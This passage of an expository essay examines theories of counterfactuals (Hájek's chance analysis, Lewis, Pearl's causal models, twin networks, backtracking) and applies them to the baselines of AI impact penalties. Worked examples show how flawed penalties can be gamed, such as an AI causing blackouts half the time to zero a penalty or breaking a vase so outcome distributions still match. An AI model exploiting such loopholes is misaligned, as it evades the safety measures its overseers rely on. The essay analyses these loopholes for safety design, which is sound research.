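where t is a time shortly before events settled that A was false. Hájek ends his case against similarity with a version of this, and calls t a "fork time". His example is a tritium atom that didn't decay last year. If it had decayed, when would it have done so? Lewis's weights favour the last instant of December, because that preserves the most actual history. But the chance of decay is highest at the start of the year and falls steadily, so December is the least likely month. The chance analysis gets this right, and it gives the untossed fair coin a probability of one half without any ties to break.

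The conditional chance ch(C|A) is sometimes undefined, however. It usually means the chance of A and C together divided by the chance of A, so if A never had any chance of happening, the formula divides by zero, as the lawyers' formula did for the bakery.

### How long before is "shortly before"?

If time has no smallest step, there may be no last moment before events settle whether A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses using the moment when A was most likely instead, but if A's chance fell slowly, that moment could lie far in the past. For some values of A, such as "cats can talk", it is also hard to name any time at which events settled that A is false.

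Choosing the latest possible t would be a mistake anyway. In the last instant before Nixon failed to press the button, he could only have pressed it by suddenly lunging, and nobody has that in mind when supposing that he pressed it. Hájek therefore wants t to be shortly "but not too shortly" before the antecedent, so that events can lead up to it smoothly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests imagining the time when the antecedent had its best chance, which for Nixon might be the height of the Cold War during his presidency. He leaves this rule out of the definition to keep the definition flexible.

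That flexibility can change the answer a lot. Suppose a rocket is due to launch on Friday, and a storm has an even chance of arriving on Wednesday. In calm weather the director always launches, and the rocket reaches orbit 95 times in 100. In a storm she launches one time in ten, and half of those launches reach orbit. This week the storm came and she cancelled.

The chance of the rocket reaching orbit, given a launch, was about 91% on Monday and 50% on Friday morning, with the storm overhead. Monday's figure was higher because at that point a launch would probably have meant calm weather. A launch was also likelier on Monday than on Friday (55% against 10%), so Hájek's rule of thumb favours 91% as the chance that the rocket would have reached orbit if the director had launched. But 50% is the relevant figure for judging whether she was right to cancel.

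### Branching histories

The problem goes away if possible histories form a tree that grows in separate steps. At each node there is one past, and the branches leading out of it are the things that could happen next, each with its own chance. Suppose a single node decides whether A happens, as when a coin toss decides whether a machine starts. "Shortly before" can then mean "at that node". We keep the past up to the node, take the branches on which A happens, and average over the histories h that follow:

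value if A = Σ_h ch(h | A, past up to the node) × reward(h)

This also settles Goodman's question for everything before the fork, since all the branches share that history. Events after the fork follow from the chances in the tree.

The rocket doesn't fit this picture because two nodes affect the launch, the weather on Wednesday and the director's nerve on Friday. An antecedent such as "if nobody had built this AI" fits much worse, since thousands of decisions went into building it, each at its own node. But a designer can choose an antecedent with a definite fork by having one physical random event determine whether the system starts or whether a signal gets through. Armstrong's quantum event and Armstrong and Levinstein's unstable gas both provide such a fork.

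### Are most counterfactuals false?

The chance analysis gives a clear meaning to "the chance of C would have been x", but not to a plain "C would have happened". Hannes Leitgeb counts the plain version as true if the conditional chance of C is very high. Hájek requires it to be exactly 1. Few everyday counterfactuals meet that standard, and Hájek accepts that most are therefore false (*Most Counterfactuals are False*).

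Hájek thinks it is false that a coin that is never tossed would have landed heads if tossed, because a chance process that never ran has no outcome. He thinks this even when tails is very unlikely. Suppose tails has a chance of one in a million, and someone concludes that the coin would have landed heads, on the rule that very likely things would happen. She has to say the same about each of 100 million imagined tosses. If each would have landed heads, then they all would have, by a step called agglomeration that both Lewis's and Stalnaker's logics allow. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and we should expect about a hundred tails. Her rule therefore also implies that at least one toss would have landed tails, which contradicts her conclusion that they all would have landed heads. Hájek keeps agglomeration and rejects the rule.

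Quantum mechanics extends the result to counterfactuals about ordinary life. If I jumped, there would be a tiny chance that I wouldn't come down, so "if I jumped, I would come down" is false. Hájek adds that such sentences are close enough to the truth to assert, much as people say that France is hexagonal.

There are several ways to resist:

- Leitgeb keeps the rule about high chances and gives up agglomeration. The cost is that C and D can each be things that would have happened while "C and D" is not.
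- Karen Lewis argues that ordinary conversations exclude the freak possibilities as irrelevant. Critics reply that she must then either deny what physics implies about those chances, or deny that a chance of something happening means that it might happen.
- Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. The coin would then have landed one way or the other, but we can't know which. Hájek examines this idea in *Contra counterfactism* and rejects it.
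- Alexander Kocurek holds that most counterfactuals are unsettled rather than false, like many claims about the future.

Leitgeb's answer is probably closest to how people talk, and Hájek's seems more consistent. Everyone in this dispute can agree that the biased coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads if tossed. They disagree about whether that makes the sentence "If the coin were tossed, it would land heads" true. A design that calculates expected values uses only the probability, so it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

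The argument does affect rules that depend on a plain "would". If an AI may act only when the vase would survive, then on Hájek's standard it could never act, because every action leaves a tiny chance that the vase breaks. Very unlikely events can also matter to an expected value if the designer doesn't limit the rewards, because a large enough reward can outweigh any small probability.

### Setting a variable by hand

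A structural causal model consists of variables, equations that specify how some of them depend on others, and random background inputs called noise. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, adapts an example from Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework. Two riflemen aim at a deserter, and each fires if and only if the captain gives the order. Writing C for the order, L and R for the left and right riflemen firing, and D for the deserter's death, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are

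L := C

R := C

D := L or R

The sign ":=" shows the direction of dependence. The captain's order determines whether the left rifleman fires, and not the reverse.

Suppose the captain stays silent. To find out what would have happened had the left rifleman fired, we replace his equation with L = 1 and leave everything else unchanged. This is the intervention do(L = 1). The captain is still silent and the right rifleman doesn't fire, but the deserter dies. If we instead observed the left rifleman firing, we would conclude that the captain had given the order, and therefore that the right rifleman had fired too.

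The method assumes that we can replace one equation without disturbing the others, a property called modularity. Physical changes often don't work this way. Gallow imagines someone standing on a digital scale, whose display depends on the force on its surface. Lifting the person off makes the display read zero, but this isn't an intervention on the display, because it changes the display by changing the force. Keeping the person off by putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale isn't an intervention on the person's force either, because the rat changes how the display depends on that force.

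Cutting the power to a building stops an AI running there, but it also turns off the lamps and lifts. If a designer writes do(AI off) but estimates the result from past power cuts, the estimate will include the effects of losing the lamps and lifts.

### Three quantities

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) summarises as association, intervention and, at the top, counterfactuals. The rungs are easiest to compare if we write their quantities in the same form. Let u be all the noise in the model, and let Y_x(u) be the value Y takes when we set X to x and the noise is u. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

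| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Conditional probability | P(Y = y \| X = x) = Σ_u P(u \| X = x) · 1{Y_x(u) = y} |
| Intervention | P(Y = y \| do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(u) · 1{Y_x(u) = y} |
| Case-level counterfactual | P(Y_x = y \| E = e) = Σ_u P(u \| E = e) · 1{Y_x(u) = y} |

All three average the same function and differ only in how they weight the noise. Conditional probability uses the noise distribution among cases where X was x. Intervention uses the distribution in the whole population. The case-level counterfactual uses the distribution given the evidence E about this case, and E may include the fact that X was not x.

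To compute a case-level counterfactual, we infer the noise from the evidence, set X to its new value, and then rerun the equations to predict Y. In the cancelled rocket example, the director cancels only in storms, so we infer from the cancellation that there was a storm. We keep the storm, set the launch to "yes", and get a 50% chance of orbit. Intervening without any evidence about the week gives 72.5%, halfway between the figures for calm and stormy weather. The conditional probability is the 91% from Monday, because most real launches take place in calm weather.

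Déletang and colleagues' simulator can produce the case-level answer exactly when it reruns an episode with the same random seed. Morgenbesser's bettor seems to reason the same way, since she holds the coin toss fixed and so would have won. If the counterfactual history diverges from the actual one before the toss, the chance analysis gives her only a one-half chance of winning.

Case-level answers require more knowledge than the other two. If a drug trial assigns the drug by lottery and half the patients in each group die, two different models could explain the result. In one, the drug does nothing, and half of all patients die anyway. In the other, the drug saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have lived. Both models predict the same trial results, however many patients take part. But for a patient who took the drug and died, the first model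 implies that she would have died without it, and the second that she would have lived. A designer who asks for a case-level counterfactual therefore has to justify the model's equations, because even a perfect experiment on the antecedent may not determine the answer.

### Two worlds with the same noise

Inferring the noise can be slow in a large model. Balke and Pearl introduced a shortcut in 1994, the twin network, which *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains step by step. We copy the model and mark the copied variables with a star. The original variables represent the actual world and the starred ones the counterfactual world, and both sets receive the same noise. We then cut the arrows leading into X*, set X* to x, and ask for

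P(Y* = y | E = e, X* = x).

This is now an ordinary conditional probability in a larger network. In the rocket's network, the actual half contains the cancellation and the starred half contains a launch. The cancellation is evidence about the weather, which both halves share, so it changes the probability that the starred rocket reaches orbit.

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses twin networks for medical models in which updating all the noise directly would generally be intractable. Adding the second world doesn't make the problem much harder in principle. The difficulty of exact calculation depends heavily on a network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its connections are. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original network has treewidth w, a network with N worlds has treewidth at most N(w + 1) − 1, which is 2w + 1 for two worlds.

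Whether it is reasonable to share the noise between worlds depends on what the noise represents. Sharing is reasonable for the weather, which a rocket launch doesn't influence, but less clearly so for a dice throw that happens later in both worlds with a different person throwing in each. If the model gives the dice their own noise term, they land the same way whoever throws them, which may reflect how the model is set up more than how dice behave. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* also describes a more general setup in which some noise variables change their state over time.

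### When conditioning gives the same answer as intervening

Conditional probabilities are convenient because we can estimate them by counting. An intervention usually requires a causal model. But there is a condition under which the two agree: **a random event settles the antecedent, and that event is independent of every other cause of the outcome and affects the outcome only through the antecedent.**

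This follows from the formulas. We can split the noise into r, the random event that settles X, and w, everything else that affects Y. Since r affects Y only through X, Y depends only on w once we set X. Since r settles X and is independent of w, P(w | X = x) = P(w). The first two formulas then have the same weights, so P(Y | x) = P(Y | do(x)), provided that X = x has nonzero probability.

Researchers rely on this when they assign treatments by lottery in medical trials. If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it to the sickest patients, and the conditional probability of recovery then reflects how ill those patients were. A lottery removes the connection between illness and treatment. In the rocket example, the director could toss a coin to decide whether to launch, regardless of the weather. Half of the launches would then take place in storms, and the success rate among actual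 launches would be 72.5%, the same as under the intervention.

The argument depends on each part of the condition. Suppose the director's coin also decides which crew runs the control room, with the better crew on duty whenever there is a launch. The coin is still fair and independent of the weather, but the success rate among launches now includes the effect of the better crew. An agent can cause the same problem by learning the result of the random event early and preparing differently for each result. The event then affects the outcome through the agent's preparations as well as through the antecedent.

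Selecting launches after they happen can also make the conditional probability differ from the probability under intervention. If we count only the launches that made the news, and the press mostly reports disasters, the estimate can be biased even though the coin is fair.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two distortions might offset each other. A weaker condition also works within a given history h. If the random event is independent of the other causes given h, then P(Y | x, h) = P(Y | do(x), h). For example, if the director uses a coin that is biased towards cancelling in storms, P(Y | x) and P(Y | do(x)) differ overall but agree among stormy weeks and among calm ones.

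This explains why conditional probability and intervention can agree in branching histories. At a single fork, everything earlier is already fixed, so the antecedent can't be evidence about it. If later chance events depend on the fork only through the antecedent, conditioning on the antecedent at the fork gives the same chance as intervening to make it true. In the rocket example, the weather was still undecided on Monday, so a launch was evidence about it.

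The agreement doesn't extend to counterfactuals about individual cases. The drug trial fully met the condition, but it couldn't show whether the patient who died would have survived with different treatment.

### What makes the equations correct

An equation can fit everything that actually happens and still be wrong about what would happen otherwise. On a popular view, which Gallow traces to Christopher Hitchcock, a system of equations represents a family of counterfactuals and is correct when they are true. Using the equations to determine which counterfactuals are true would then be circular, which is the problem Goodman identified.

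Gallow argues that this view also fails to guarantee modularity. He proposes that some variables determine another when their values are sufficient for its value within a certain region of possibilities. Others treat causal dependence between types of event as basic, or try to derive it from patterns of probability. These proposals avoid the circularity, though Gallow's still requires specifying the region.

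The circle matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher, because an engineer can test "if the switch is up, the lamp is on" by flipping the switch, without first defining what makes it true. The circle becomes a practical problem when nobody can run the test. That will be the case for most of the equations relevant to an impact penalty that compares the actual world with one where nobody switched the AI on.

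Even a tested equation holds only for a range of possibilities. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald describes a hiker, Kenny, who drops a lit match onto dry kindling and starts a forest fire. The model has one variable for whether the match is lit or dead and another for whether the kindling is dry or wet, and there is a fire only if the match is lit and the kindling is dry. Each variable's values must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and different variables must represent distinct things. McDonald argues that even a model that meets these requirements is accurate only relative to a "modal profile", a specification of how the parts of the situation could have gone differently.

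According to the model, there would have been no fire if the match had been dead. That is correct if every dead match under consideration is cold. If we also consider matches that went out a moment ago and are still glowing, the same equation is wrong, although nothing about the actual forest has changed. Similarly, a variable with the values "AI on" and "AI off" may be accurate if "off" means an idle machine, but inaccurate if it also covers a world where the owners bought a competitor's AI instead.

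McDonald (2022) concludes in *Actual Causation* that causal models need a notion of aptness, just as Lewis's theory needs a notion of similarity, and that aptness is no less obscure. This seems a fair objection to causal models as a theory of English. For a designer, though, a causal model has an advantage over similarity that a written list of premises also has, because a reviewer can dispute each variable, value and equation.

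### How the logic compares with Lewis's

Causal models and closest-world theories obey many of the same rules, though they look very different. Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, show that every valid principle for causal models without feedback, in the language they use, follows from two properties. The first, effectiveness, is that X equals x whenever we set it to x. The second, composition, is that setting another variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Both properties also hold in Lewis's closest-world theory, so Galles and Pearl concluded that causal models without feedback add no restrictions to it.

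Models with feedback, where two variables can each depend on the other, have a third property called reversibility, which Lewis's theory doesn't guarantee. Roughly, if setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y equals y even when neither is set.

Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found a mistake in Galles and Pearl's conclusion. They had set aside one of Lewis's axioms because it contains "or", which their language couldn't express in an antecedent, but the axiom matters. Causal models without feedback correspond to only some of Lewis's structures. If we allow feedback but require the equations to have a unique solution, neither framework can express everything the other can.

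*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* brings Lewis's semantics closer to causal models by defining his vague "small miracle" as the smallest change to a set of causal rules that makes the antecedent true. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that many of Lewis's structures can match the same causal model. These structures give the same results for everything the model can express, but they may differ on which worlds are closest for other antecedents. A designer who has only the causal model therefore can't evaluate counterfactuals with those antecedents, which may include "if the AI had not acted".

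### "If it had not acted"

An intervention, written do(…), sets a variable to one value. If the variable can only be 0 or 1, "not 1" means 0, so the intervention is well defined. But suppose a robot can stand still, carry a vase to a shelf, or smash the room, and it carries the vase. "If it had not carried the vase" then means "if it had stood still or smashed the room", and do(…) is not defined for "or".

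Philosophers disagree about what such sentences mean in English. If either of two switches would turn on the light, it seems to follow that the left one would and that the right one would. This inference is called simplification of disjunctive antecedents. McKay and van Inwagen offered a counterexample in 1977. Suppose Spain preferred the Axis to the Allies in the Second World War. Then it may be true that if Spain had joined either the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. Simplification then implies that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis, which is absurd.

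Lewis's theory rejects simplification, because only the closest worlds count and they may all belong to one of the alternatives. Hájek thinks this makes the theory too selective. For someone who is closer to Rome than to Baghdad, it could imply that "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". In 2012, Rachael Briggs extended causal models to antecedents with "or" in a way that makes simplification valid. On that approach, "if the robot had not carried the vase, the room would have been intact" is false, because the robot might have smashed the vase instead, and then the room would not have been intact. That may be the right verdict about the sentence, but it doesn't give an impact penalty a baseline.

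Conditional probability does give a baseline, by weighting the alternatives by their probability. This is dangerous for an AI because those probabilities depend on the AI's own policy. Suppose the robot's policy is to carry the vase 99 times in 100, smash the room once, and never stand still. Whenever it doesn't carry the vase, it smashes the room. If those cases are the baseline, almost anything the robot does while carrying the vase will look harmless by comparison.

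The designer can prevent this by specifying one alternative, such as the null action of Krakovna and colleagues, and computing the result of do(action = null). The model has an equation for what happens if the robot stands still, even if the robot's policy never includes that action. The probabilities that the policy gives to the other actions at that step no longer affect the baseline.

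## One case computed under each theory

An invented case shows how much the theories' results can differ. At 9 a.m. an engineer sends a signal to switch on an AI. The signal passes through an unstable gas, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's design, and random noise in the gas blocks it with probability 0.005. An electricity grid failure at 8 a.m. would also block it, and this has an independent probability of 0.005. The hospital across town loses power if and only if the grid fails. If the signal gets through, the AI sits idle all day.

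The AI has no effect on the hospital, so an impact penalty ought to come out at zero.

### The hospital

| Grid at eight | Gas at nine | Probability | Signal | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Quiet | 0.990025 | Passes | Has power |
| Holds | Noisy | 0.004975 | Blocked | Has power |
| Fails | Quiet | 0.004975 | Blocked | Blackout |
| Fails | Noisy | 0.000025 | Blocked | Blackout |

The three rows with a blocked signal add up to 0.009975, and the two with a blackout add up to 0.005. So

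P(blackout | blocked) = 0.005 / 0.009975 ≈ 0.501

P(blackout | passed) = 0

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalties is the largest gap between an outcome's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. In this case the penalty is 0.501 out of a maximum of 1, even though the AI did nothing. It is this high because a blocked signal is evidence of a grid failure. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but say in a footnote that someone interested in causal consequences may prefer a counterfactual supposition.

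The error also gives the AI an incentive to do harm. If the AI itself blacks out the hospital with probability q, the gap becomes |q − 0.501|, so it can bring the penalty to zero by causing a blackout in about half of its runs.

Making the gas less likely to block the signal makes this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein want the signal to get through almost always, and they reason that a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is. That works as long as only the gas can stop the signal. But if noise in the gas blocks the signal with a probability of one in a million, and the grid failure still has a probability of 0.005, the grid failure causes nearly every blocked signal, and P(blackout | blocked) rises to 0.9998.

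Intervening on the signal does not change the probability that the grid fails, so the probability of a blackout is 0.005 under both do(blocked) and do(passed), and the impact is zero.

Imaging gives the same two figures if we hold the past fixed. To suppose that the signal didn't get through, we move the top row's probability of 0.990025 to the row below it, where the grid also held, and leave the blackout rows with their 0.005. To suppose that it did get through, we move the blackout rows' probability to worlds where the grid failed at eight and the signal somehow passed at nine, so the hospital is still dark.

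These figures apply before anyone knows what happened at eight. If the AI is running, the grid must have held. On the branching-histories approach, histories then branch at nine, with the gas. The grid has held in both branches, so the probability of a blackout is 0 in each. The chance analysis gives the same result if its "shortly before" falls between eight and nine. If it falls at seven, the grid could still fail, and the chance of a blackout given a blocked signal is 0.501.

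Lewis's 1979 weights also rule out a blackout. A world where the gas blocks the signal matches ours until nine, while a world where the grid fails departs from ours at eight, so the gas world is closer. This result depends on the weights, since *Causality Without Causal Models* points out that closest-world theories as such allow changes upstream of the antecedent. Premise semantics gives no verdict without further instructions, because we can make room for a blocked signal by dropping either "the grid held" or "the gas was quiet". The strict conditional gives none either if both kinds of world are accessible.

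Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures already includes a fix. It compares the probabilities of later events with the AI on and off, given background information from before the signal. Both blackout probabilities are 0 if that information includes the state of the grid at eight, but the 0.501 reappears if it doesn't.

### Letting the past change

Backtracking also restores the large figure. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) proposes a method that keeps all the equations of the causal model and changes the noise instead, so that the antecedent comes about through those equations. The user has to supply a probability for each imagined setting of the noise, given the actual setting. At one extreme, the imagined noise is independent of the actual noise, and the result is again the conditional probability, 0.501.

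One might expect a milder version to give a smaller figure. Suppose each noise term keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise gets a fresh draw, a rule that von Kügelgen and colleagues take from Lucas and Kemp's work on how people reason. On a morning when the grid and the gas were both fine, each goes wrong in the imagined world with probability p = 0.005(1 − s). Given that at least one of them went wrong, the probability that the grid did is

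p / (2p − p²) = 1 / (2 − p)

This lies between 0.5 and 0.502 for every s below 1, so even a world that shares nearly all its noise with ours has a blackout about half the time. At s = 1 no failure can occur, and the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

Two recent papers offer ways to narrow the choice. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) has the designer list the noise terms that may change and keeps the others at their actual values. The probability of a blackout is then 0 if only the gas may change and 1 if only the grid may change. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) selects the imagined noise closest to the actual noise. With 0 for "fine" and 1 for "failed", a change in the gas is as far from the actual noise as a change in the grid, so the rule allows any probability of a blackout from 0 to 1.

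Liu and colleagues also have an example with the same structure as the hospital. A single stop signal has halted two production lines, A and B. Had line A kept running, would line B have kept running too? The answer is no if someone had overridden the stop on line A, and yes if no stop signal had come. Liu and colleagues accept both answers and say the choice depends on whether the question is about an outside manipulation or a different history under the same mechanisms.

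For an impact penalty, that choice seems easy. The designer wants to know what switching on the AI did to the hospital, so what a failed start would imply about the grid is irrelevant. People also tend to reason this way. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people backtrack more when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most don't backtrack when asked about its effects.

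A designer can avoid the dispute by changing the wiring. Suppose the start-up line gets its own battery, so that a grid failure still blacks out the hospital but no longer stops the signal. Only the gas can block the signal now, and the gas is independent of the grid. P(blackout | blocked) and P(blackout | passed) are both 0.005, the same as under intervention. If we hold fixed the fact that the grid stayed up, both are 0. A blocked signal is no longer evidence about the grid, even if we backtrack, so under each theory the probability of a blackout is the same whether the AI is on or off.

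| Method | Blackout if blocked | Blackout if passed | Impact | Impact with the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.501 | 0 | 0.501 | 0 |
| Intervention | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaging, past held fixed | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Branching histories, grid held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest world, 1979 weights | No | No | None | None |
| Backtracking, gas and grid may both change | About 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | 0 |

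### A coin toss at noon

Suppose that in the battery example someone also tosses a fair coin at noon, and the idle AI cannot affect the result. The penalty is 1 if the actual result differs from the result in the baseline, and 0 if they match.

The coin has a 0.5 chance of heads in both worlds, but that doesn't tell us how often the results match. Let c be the probability of heads in both. The probability of heads in the actual world only is then 0.5 − c, and so is the probability of heads in the baseline only. This gives

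expected mismatch = 1 − 2c

Since c can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the expected penalty can be anything from 0 to 1.

If the two worlds share their noise, the coin lands the same way in both, so c is 0.5 and the penalty is 0. If a program draws the two results independently, c is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, although the AI did nothing. The designer can also compare the probability of heads in each world without pairing the results. Both probabilities are 0.5, so the penalty is 0.

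One measure in Naiff and Goel's review is the expected distance between the features of the actual state and those of a random baseline state. The formula doesn't specify whether the two states share their noise. With the coin as the only feature, the distance is 0 if they do and 0.5 if they don't.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that gives an agent extra reward for staying able to do later tasks that would also have been possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The algorithm samples the agent's next state and the baseline's next state independently.

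In an appendix, however, they explain why they would like to share the noise. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. They therefore want to compare the outcome of the agent's actions with what would otherwise have happened in that particular case, using the same random seed, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

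In the same room, independent draws not only add a constant to the penalty but also reward the agent for interfering with the person, which is what Krakovna and colleagues set out to prevent. Suppose we penalize any mismatch between the actual vase and the baseline vase. If the agent is idle, the expected mismatch is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it guards the vase so that it never breaks, only the baseline vase can break, and the expected mismatch falls to 0.1. With shared noise, or if we compare distributions, guarding the vase instead raises the penalty from 0 to 0.1.

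### Comparing distributions in practice

Comparing distributions works better than sharing noise between worlds in chaotic environments, where tiny changes grow into large ones. We stipulated that the idle AI cannot affect the coin, but in a real room the heat from an idle computer might disturb the air enough to change the toss. The two results could then differ about half the time even if the worlds shared all their noise, while the odds stayed fifty-fifty in both. For this reason, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) recommends averaging over all outside disturbances and comparing the resulting probabilities.

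Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had already built a benchmark along these lines, *SafeLife 1.0*, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. They take 1,000 successive states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, then compare how often each cell is alive. Even two samples without the agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of states. For comparison, the share of heads in two sets of 1,000 fair coin tosses differs by about 0.018 on average.

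Taking all the samples from one run works if the run visits its possible states about as often as chance would predict. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that their environment roughly meets this condition when the agent doesn't act. A coin that somebody tosses once and leaves on the table fails it, because each run would record one result 1,000 times. The two samples would then either agree completely or disagree completely, and the expected penalty for the idle AI would return to 0.5.

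### An AI that turns the coin over

Now suppose the AI always turns the coin over after it lands. With shared noise, the actual result is always the opposite of the baseline result, so the penalty is 1. With independent draws, the penalty stays at 0.5, because the coin is still equally likely to end up heads or tails. For the same reason, the two distributions are still identical and their difference is 0.

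The table adds an AI that always leaves the coin showing heads.

| What the AI does | Shared noise | Independent draws | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns the coin over | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always leaves it on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Independent draws give all three AIs the same penalty. Comparing distributions detects the AI that always chooses heads, but not the one that reverses the result.

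This is more worrying with the vase than with the coin. An agent could catch the vase every time the person knocks it, and smash it in one ninth of the cases where the person doesn't. The vase would still break 10% of the time, because 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The distributions would match even though the agent caused every break.

Penalties based on expected values have the same weakness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of them, attainable utility preservation. This penalty compares how much reward the AI could expect to collect after an action and after a baseline action, on each of several auxiliary goals. Suppose the AI can install a device that will reverse the result of the coin toss, and has no other way to influence it. Before the toss, a goal that gives a reward of 1 for heads has an expected value of 0.5 with or without the device, so the device's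 effect on the coin adds nothing to the penalty.

The result changes if the comparison starts after the toss. Suppose the coin has landed on tails and the AI then turns it over. The coin is certain to show tails in the baseline and heads in the actual world, so even comparing distributions gives a penalty of 1. A design that compares afresh from the current state at every step can therefore detect tampering with a chance event that has already happened, but it can still miss a device that the AI installs before the toss.

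### Where the differences come from

In the hospital case, the gap between 0.501 and 0 comes from the semantics. Two designers who agree that only the AI's effects should count could still get these two figures, because one conditions on the blocked signal and the other intervenes on it. The designer who conditions has made a mistake by her own standards. The difference between 0.005 and 0 cancels out of the penalty. It arises because 0.005 is an average over mornings, while 0 is for a morning when the grid held.

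In the coin case, two designers can agree on the intervention, the causal model and every probability in each world, and still disagree about what counts as an impact. The first gives the AI that reverses the coin a penalty of 1, because the first cares how this toss came out. The second gives it a penalty of 0 and cares only about the odds, much as Armstrong and Levinstein do about the capricious voter's breakfast. Both views are reasonable. Someone about to bet on the coin has no reason to object to the reversing device, but someone who has just lost because of it does.

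The choice also limits which semantics the designer can use. She needs only chances to penalize changes in the odds, and both Hájek's analysis and an intervention can supply them. If she penalizes a changed result, she also needs an answer to how the coin would have landed in the baseline. A causal model with shared noise gives one, but Hájek's analysis gives only a chance of one half, as it did for Morgenbesser's bettor. As with the drug trial, no experiment can show what the result would have been, so somebody has to write it into the model.

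Independent draws fit neither view of impact. The idle AI gets 0.5 because the program generates fresh random numbers for the baseline, and a reviewer can check the code for this.

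## Reading the baseline in an impact penalty

Published impact penalties differ in much the same way as the two designers in the hospital case. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities conditional on whether the AI starts, while most later penalties replace the agent's action with a null action and run a model forward. These later designs avoid the hospital error as long as the model is right. Most of their known faults come instead from the choice of when the alternative departs from what actually happened.

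### A signal that might not get through

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. u has a ceiling but R does not, so the AI can't keep making up for a larger impact by doing better at its task.

R compares the event X, in which the start-up signal passes through the unstable gas and switches the AI on, with the event ¬X, in which the gas blocks it. A world with a running AI will never match a world without one particle for particle, so the comparison has to use rough descriptions. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world w by a long list of measurements, V_w, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. They call this coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed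 at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, because it would give away whether the AI was on. They expect to need millions or billions of measurements, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing many of them. One version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability for any list:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This formula's penalty can shrink as the list of measurements gets longer. Suppose the measurements are the results of 20 independent fair coin tosses, and the AI makes the first coin land heads. Without the AI, each list of results had a probability of about one in a million. Lists that begin with heads are now twice as likely, and the others are impossible, so the largest gap is still only about one in a million. If the first coin were the only measurement, the gap would be 0.5. With billions of measurements, an AI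 that ruined the world in an unpredictable way might receive almost no penalty, because no single list would become likely. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too. One of these is half the sum of the gaps over all lists, which brings the penalty for fixing the coin back to 0.5.

Rough descriptions don't deal with chaos on their own, since they would presumably include the winner of an election. The AI that served apricots on election day avoids the penalty only because nobody could have predicted the voter's reaction.

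This makes the penalty depend on how well the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. But an AI that could foresee the voter's reaction would be penalised for serving the apricots even if it served them only because it had run out of biscuits. Lindner and colleagues point out that a very good predictor in a chaotic world may find that every ordinary action has large consequences, in which case the safest way to avoid the penalty is to do nothing.

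### What the noise buys

Armstrong and Levinstein chose conditional probability for simplicity, and the gas makes up for much of what it lacks by keeping the formula defined and providing a definite point where the compared worlds diverge. If the noise in the gas also meets the independence condition, conditioning on the signal gives the same result as intervening on it. The penalty therefore uses a conditional formula but gives the causal result only if the engineers build the switch properly.

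Even if the switch is well built, the owners can try again after a failed start. Suppose the AI, once running, would certainly cause some disaster D, and that after a blocked signal the owners get it running the next day with probability 0.9. Then P(D | X) is 1 and P(D | ¬X) is 0.9, so the gap for D is only 0.1.

Replacing conditional probability with an intervention would not change these figures, because the blocked signal causes the second attempt. The designer has to change the antecedent instead, from "the signal is blocked" to something like "the signal is blocked and nobody finds out". Armstrong and Levinstein propose putting the AI in a sealed box that hides whether it is active. They also suggest, without developing the idea, that the AI could be made to ignore later attempts to start it.

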